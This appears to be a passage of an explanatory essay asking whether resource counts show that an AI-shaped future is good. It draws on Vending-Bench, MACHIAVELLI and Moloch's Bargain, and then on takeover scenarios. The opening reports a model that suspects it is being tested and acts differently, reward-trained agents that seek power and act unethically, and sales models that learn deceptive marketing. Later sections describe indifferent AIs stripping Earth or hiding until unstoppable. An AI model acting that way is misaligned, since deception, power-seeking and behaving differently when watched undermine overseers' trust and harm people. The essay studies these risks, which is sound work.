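Newer models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper during its run and suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Honest behaviour over a simulated year is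 therefore weaker evidence of honesty elsewhere if the model has guessed that it is being tested.

A proper test would run the same model many times, with and without instructions to be honest, and record how often it lied as well as how much money it earned.

### MACHIAVELLI

An earlier study, *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023), came closer to that design. It introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from 134 text-based adventure games. In each scene, the player reads a passage and picks one of several actions. Players earn points for reaching goals the game's author set. The games contain more than half a million scenes, many about ambition, loyalty or money.

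Pan and colleagues used a language model to label the scenes, after checking that its labels were more accurate than those of paid human annotators. The labels record whether an action is unethical (such as theft, lying or killing), how it affects other characters' wellbeing, and how much power it gives the player. Each playthrough therefore gets separate scores for reward, harm and power-seeking. For comparison, Pan and colleagues also ran an agent that chose its actions at random.

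One type of agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. It collected more points than the random agent, but it also committed more ethical violations, showed less concern for others' wellbeing and sought more power. Nobody had trained it to be cruel, but the games often reward ruthless choices and the training did not account for harm to others.

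To make the agents behave better, Pan and colleagues then gave the language-model agents written moral instructions and gave the trained agents an "artificial conscience", a second model that lowered the scores of actions it classified as immoral. Both methods reduced harm, generally with some loss of reward. But some language-model agents got more reward than the random agent while doing less harm. Pan and colleagues concluded that developers can make progress on competence and moral behavior at the same time.

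This is better evidence than the vending-machine scores because the labels apply to every agent in the same way and the researchers themselves changed the agents' instructions. But the size of the trade-off depends on what the games' writers chose to reward. Traitors score well in a game that rewards betrayal, so a different collection of games could give a different result.

Batu El and James Zou found a similar trade-off in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), where they trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. When the models learned to write better sales pitches, sales rose 6.3% but deceptive marketing rose 14%, despite instructions to stick to the truth. An investor looking only at sales would have seen an improvement. These models were much weaker than the ones now running vending machines, and the customers were also language models, so the percentages may not apply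 to real shops.

Researchers who build business simulations have also become less satisfied with a single score. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, starts from the premise that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It lists newer tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions or grade different parts of the business separately. These tests help explain competence, but they will still count a lie that saves 35 cents a can as a gain unless someone also records the lie.

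### From a vending machine to an economy

A high bank balance in these tests is good evidence that an agent can plan, bargain and keep track of its stock, but at best weak evidence about its conduct. The Vending-Bench results don't show whether agents with high balances are more or less likely to be honest.

We can't estimate the rate of dishonesty in a whole economy from such small simulations. The agents were told to care about one number, and in the Arena they also faced a threat of shutdown. Many real companies want profit nearly as much, but their customers can sue, their employees can talk to journalists, and a supplier who discovers a fake quote can warn others. Those pressures might make honesty more profitable than it is in a simulation. But a company run by AIs could negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once, too many for anyone to check by reading its emails.

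## Which resource measures carry some information

A high resource count rules out futures in which a war or a pandemic ends civilization before anyone builds a powerful AI, since nobody in those futures captures a star's energy or takes a planet apart. Comparing good AIs only with bad ones leaves out these collapses, and including them makes a count look somewhat more useful.

| | Good expansion | Bad expansion | Collapse without expansion |
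|---|---|---|---|
| Energy captured | Most of a star's output | Most of a star's output | Less than today |
| Matter processed | Whole planets | Whole planets | Little |
| Computation | Vast | Vast | Little or none |
| How people fare | Well | Badly, or nobody is left | Badly, or nobody is left |

Any of the first three rows distinguishes the third column from the other two, but only the last row distinguishes the first from the second.

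A good future can stay small, so a low count doesn't prove that civilization collapsed. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. If each of them used about 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses now, they would use 10¹⁵ watts in total, which is a K of 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, still short of Type I.

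Suppose that good expansion, bad expansion and collapse each have a probability of 0.3, and a small good future has the remaining 0.1. The probability of a good outcome is then 0.40. A high resource count leaves only the two kinds of expansion, which are equally likely, so the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.50. A low count leaves only the small good future and collapse, so the probability falls to 0.25. A high count has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of a good outcome, entirely because it rules out collapse. Anyone who can see collectors being built around the Sun can already rule out collapse, so measuring the collectors' output adds very little.

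More selective measures might do better. The main candidates are the share of resources that people control, the amount the builders leave untouched, the speed of expansion, and output adjusted for who receives it.

### The share that people control

If a machine seizes everything, people's share of resources falls to zero, however large the total is. Suppose that people keep control of at least a tenth of all resources in 60% of good outcomes and 10% of bad ones. Seeing that they have kept at least a tenth would then raise the probability of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.86, a likelihood ratio of 6. These percentages are made up, but the first should clearly be higher than the second, whereas a large total isn't clearly more likely in good outcomes.

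A tiny share can still be plenty, though. The AI theorist Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The hundred billion people in the common-sense utopia, at 10 kilowatts each, would need less than three parts in a trillion. If a benevolent AI looked after them and managed the rest of the solar system itself, people's share would be almost the same as under a paperclip maximizer.

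The outcome can also be bad when people control a large share of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider letting whoever reaches a star system first claim it. The few people most willing and able to grab star systems could end up controlling them. Dividing space equally among everyone alive avoids that, but some people would have no use for their portion, and others would waste it or do harm with it. In both cases people control 100% of the resources. People may also own resources on paper but have little control over them, like the investors in Christiano's story.

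The measure also depends on who counts as people. If digital minds can be conscious and the law treats them as software, humans could own everything while a far larger population of digital minds lives badly. If digital minds get the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run most of society, so the human share would fall towards zero. Some would call that fair, but Moorhouse and MacAskill note that anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see it as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

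### What the builders leave alone

Another measure is what an expanding civilization has left unused, especially the sunlight that reaches Earth and the living things that depend on it.

By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures, burning the biomass on a patch of land would release only as much energy as the patch receives from ten days of sunlight. The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so at 10⁸ joules per square metre, the biomass on it holds roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, which is as much energy as the Sun emits in 40 microseconds.

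Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI could also spare that sunlight with almost no loss. Yudkowsky argues against the inference, which people sometimes make, that it therefore would. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, for whom the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault can easily afford $77, but that doesn't mean he will give it to a stranger for a purpose he doesn't care about.

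Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to earn the sunlight through trade. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the theorem assumes that both countries continue to exist. An AI may be able to produce more with a patch of sunlight than the people living under it can.

*But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the EA Forum, gives two further reasons why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone. Extra energy could speed up its probes, so they would reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. And people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival.

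These arguments are meant as warnings, but they also make a living Earth better evidence of a good outcome. If an indifferent AI would almost never spare the Earth, an AI that has spared it probably isn't indifferent. If, once the swarm around the Sun is nearly complete, the Earth still has its sunlight in 95% of good outcomes and 5% of bad ones, then observing a sunlit Earth has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the probability of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.95. For a future run by AIs, none of the total counts has a likelihood ratio close to 19.

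The 5% figure is open to dispute, because many badly designed AIs might care about people a little, enough to give up a two-billionth of their income. If half of them did, the ratio would be only 1.9 and the probability would rise to 0.66. The EA Forum post says that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals, but it doesn't argue this in depth. The post's own example of horses, some of which outlived their usefulness because people like them, casts some doubt on this. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up a similarly faint fondness for people, but nobody knows how likely that is.

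Even on the favourable figures, the test works only late in the process. If a swarm doubles in size every year and now blocks half the Sun's light, it blocked about one part in 2,000 ten years ago, and hardly anyone would have noticed. An ordinary sunny day therefore provides little evidence about an AI that has only just started building.

A living Earth also doesn't prove that people are free, or even that they still exist. An AI might keep them as specimens, or it might value forests and have removed the people. Nor does a living Earth show what is happening in the rest of the solar system, where almost all the energy goes and where computers could be running minds that suffer. An outcome that everyone is happy with could also fail the test, if people all decided to move into space or into computers and then agreed to take the Earth apart.

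### How soon expansion begins

A good society might wait before it expands. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that people today have almost no idea what the best achievable future looks like. He would aim first for a state he calls viatopia, from which society can steer towards a near-best outcome. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully and keep their options open. One version is the "long reflection", a period of deliberation before humanity does anything it can't undo.

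A long gap between being able to expand into space and expanding would be some evidence of a good outcome. There is an obvious reason to deliberate before settling space, since the first settlers may claim nearly everything that anyone will ever reach. The loss from waiting is small by comparison. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, so a thousand years of deliberation would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by at least one in a million. A paperclip maximizer has a fixed goal and so has nothing to deliberate about, and waiting would mean fewer paperclips because galaxies keep drifting out of reach.

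However, by the same arithmetic, the maximizer should also wait if a thousand years of testing would make its probes slightly less likely to fail. It might also stay quiet until nobody can stop it, or save its energy until the universe is colder, when the same energy may allow more computation. From a distance, a society that is thinking carefully also looks like one that has stagnated.

Good societies may also have reason to hurry. MacAskill notes that a settled solar system might be easier to defend than to attack. In that case, whoever sends the first wave of the fastest probes could hold almost everything permanently. A society that would prefer to deliberate for a thousand years would then risk losing almost everything if a less scrupulous rival is about to launch, unless the two can agree to wait.

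How fast a civilization uses up its resources might also reveal something about its values. Moorhouse and MacAskill list a "wrong discount rate" among the ways a future could go badly, meaning that people value later years less simply because they are later. Suppose a society discounts by 2% a year and can make next year one unit better by making every year from two centuries on half a unit worse, for a million years. The discounted loss is only 0.44 units, so the society accepts. Without discounting, it loses about half a million units to gain one. Rapid resource use would be a warning sign of such choices, but it could also mean that people alive today have urgent needs.

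### Output corrected for distribution

GDP doesn't depend on who receives the output, and an obvious remedy is to adjust it for inequality. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes an index that does this and applies it to the G7 countries from 2010 to 2026, with the effects of AI in mind. For a given country and year t, it is:

$$\text{GAGI}_t=\frac{(1-G_t)\,Y_t/\pi_t}{(1-G_{2010})\,Y_{2010}/\pi_{2010}}$$

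Y is GDP per person in constant prices, and π is the consumer price index. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person receives all the income. A result above 1 is supposed to mean that people are better off than in 2010.

Kandasamy reports that the index has grown more slowly than GDP per person in every G7 country, and that the gap widened after 2022 as investment in AI accelerated. He notes that this doesn't show AI caused the gap. A more basic problem is that most of the gap probably has little to do with inequality. The US Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the factor (1 − G) by only 3%. US consumer prices rose 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which alone lowers the index by almost 20%.

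The price adjustment is hard to justify, because Y already excludes inflation. Kandasamy answers that the two adjustments use different baskets of goods. Statisticians correct GDP for the prices of what a country produces, whereas consumer prices cover what households buy. That is a reason to correct for the difference between the two price indices, but his formula divides by the entire consumer price index. If all prices and incomes rose by 40%, his index would fall from 1 to 0.71, even though everybody could still buy what they bought before.

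Without the price term, the index is real GDP per person multiplied by (1 − G), which is a more sensible measure because it accounts for inequality. In Kandasamy's figures, the United States and Denmark have similar numbers of industrial robots, at 295 and 274 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, but Denmark's Gini coefficient is lower, at about 0.28. Kandasamy attributes the difference partly to Denmark's spending on helping unemployed people back into work, which is 2.05% of GDP, compared with 0.10% in the United States.

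Even the simpler index fails in an economy where income never reaches households. In the made-up economy based on Restrepo's model, each person receives 101 if the people own the computers and only 1 if AI-run companies do. Incomes are equal in both cases, so G is 0 and the index is 101 either way. Jones and Klenow's consumption-based index would differ between the two cases.

Consumption per person and the share of resources that people control both depend on who uses or controls the resources, so neither is purely a resource count. Sunlight on the Earth is measured in watts, but it is informative only because of who lives there. The speed of expansion is the closest of these measures to a pure count, and it is probably the hardest to interpret.

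### Value as a product of many factors

Knowing who benefits doesn't settle how good the outcome is. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still miss most of what was possible. On their scale, human extinction with no worthwhile successor has a value of 0, and the "best feasible future", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future as good as a coin toss between the two has a value of 0.5, and they call anything above that "mostly great".

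They think most futures fall short because value may work more like a product than a sum. A world of happy, free clones lacks diversity, and a world of varied, happy people engineered to obey lacks freedom. In each case a single failing might spoil most of what is good about the world. If five independent factors each reach 0.7, the product is:

$$0.7^5\approx 0.17$$

Resources might be one of the five factors. Raising that factor from 0.7 to 1 brings the total only to 0.24, and if any other factor falls to 0.03, no amount of resources can bring the total above 0.03. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several things that could go wrong, including the treatment of digital minds, the choice between a few very good lives and many modest ones, a mistaken idea of wellbeing, and bans on the most valuable experiences. Counting joules does not show whether a civilization gets any of these right.

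They also try picking each of the five factors at random between 0 and 1. The average score, which is the product of the factors, is then about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. A future counts as mostly great if it scores at least half of that, and only about one in 160 does.

That result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be good at thinking about wellbeing and freedom. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be 0.17 instead of 0.03, and about 13% of futures would be mostly great. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If the factors do tend to rise and fall together, a society's success on one is also better evidence about the rest. That seems unlikely to apply to resources, since a maximizer is good at getting those and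 bad at everything else.

A further objection is that numbers between 0 and 1 can't multiply to a negative number, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. A civilization might fill the galaxy with suffering animals or mistreated digital minds. If one factor can be negative, improving the others can make the outcome worse. With four factors at 0.7 and one at −0.7, the total is −0.17. If the first four improve to 1, the total falls to −0.7, because a larger and more capable civilization produces more of the harm. Only one factor can be negative, since two would multiply to a positive number. MacAskill says that his essays are mainly about improving good futures. He thinks that civilizations will create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he would give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If futures worse than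 nothing are more common than he thinks, a high resource count is more worrying than the original model suggests.

### Whether more is always better

Theories of value also differ on how much an extra galaxy is worth. On a linear view, such as the view that only total happiness matters, twice the resources put to the same use have twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value it could have. On this view, a low resource count is enough to show that a civilization falls far short of its potential, however happy its people are.

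On the linear view, a good outcome requires a high resource count, but a high count is far from sufficient. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of matter and energy to be far better than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated the most intense experience of their lives at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If experiences vary that much in human brains, they may vary far more in minds that engineers can design freely. A civilization could therefore fill every galaxy with pleasant lives and still achieve only a small part of the possible value.

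Many people find the linear view hard to accept. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of the common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. A linear view favours the gamble, because the best possible future is so much larger. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, although they end up thinking those intuitions are mistaken.

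A bounded view avoids this by setting a ceiling on how good things can get. For example, the first star system full of good lives might achieve half of all possible value, and each further one might close half of the remaining gap. The value of x star systems is then:

$$f(x)=1-2^{-x}$$

It matters how such a view handles bad things. It can subtract the bad from the good and apply the formula to the difference, f(good − bad), or apply the formula to each and then subtract, f(good) − f(bad). The table compares both versions with the linear view for a universe with 10²² reachable star systems, assuming that the good systems are as good as possible and the bad ones equally bad.

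| Future | Linear | Bounded, combined | Bounded, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good star system, the rest untouched | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten good star systems, the rest untouched | 10⁻²¹ | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10²² systems, all good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² systems, one of them bad | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 10²² systems, ten of them bad | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.001 |
| 10²² systems of paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

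The last four futures use the same resources, but no view gives all four the same value. If a bounded view combines good and bad, a count provides almost no information once a civilization has a few star systems. If the view keeps them separate, one bad system in 10²² is enough to lose half of all possible value. A civilization that large would need to be almost perfect to avoid that loss, so a high count starts to look like evidence of a bad outcome.

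Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate version more natural and raise a serious problem for the combined one. Suppose half the universe is wonderful and half is terrible, so the two cancel out and the value is 0. Adding a single good star system raises the value to 0.5. It seems wrong that one star system could turn a universe that is no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

They also doubt that the ceiling should apply only to what humanity adds. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilizations, then humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough stretch, so the value humanity adds is again roughly proportional to the resources it uses, as on the linear view.

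Someone unsure which view is right could average them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a linear view gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded views give it 0.8 each, for an average of 0.53. This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. The comparison methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible give the linear view more weight, which makes a low resource count look worse.

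### Views on which expansion is itself bad

Some people think settling the galaxy would be a disaster no matter who did it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who would want to leave other worlds alone, and people who focus on suffering and expect a larger civilization to contain more of it. On such views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe untouched forever. Others would see that as a waste of almost everything, because they think a planet full of flourishing lives is better than a barren one.

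The same measurement can therefore be good news for one person and terrible news for another. The next table uses the four futures from the start of this comparison, with probabilities of 0.3 each for good expansion, bad expansion and collapse, and 0.1 for a small good future. For the linear view, it assumes that one in ten good expansions uses its resources almost as well as possible, though Moorhouse and MacAskill might think that share is too high.

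| What counts as success | Before measuring | After a high count | After a low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well, at any scale | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Most of the possible value, on a linear view | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| People live well and leave other worlds alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

A high count has the greatest effect in the last row, where it rules out success. Someone who cares more about untouched worlds than about people might also count some of the collapses as successes, and would then welcome a low count even more.
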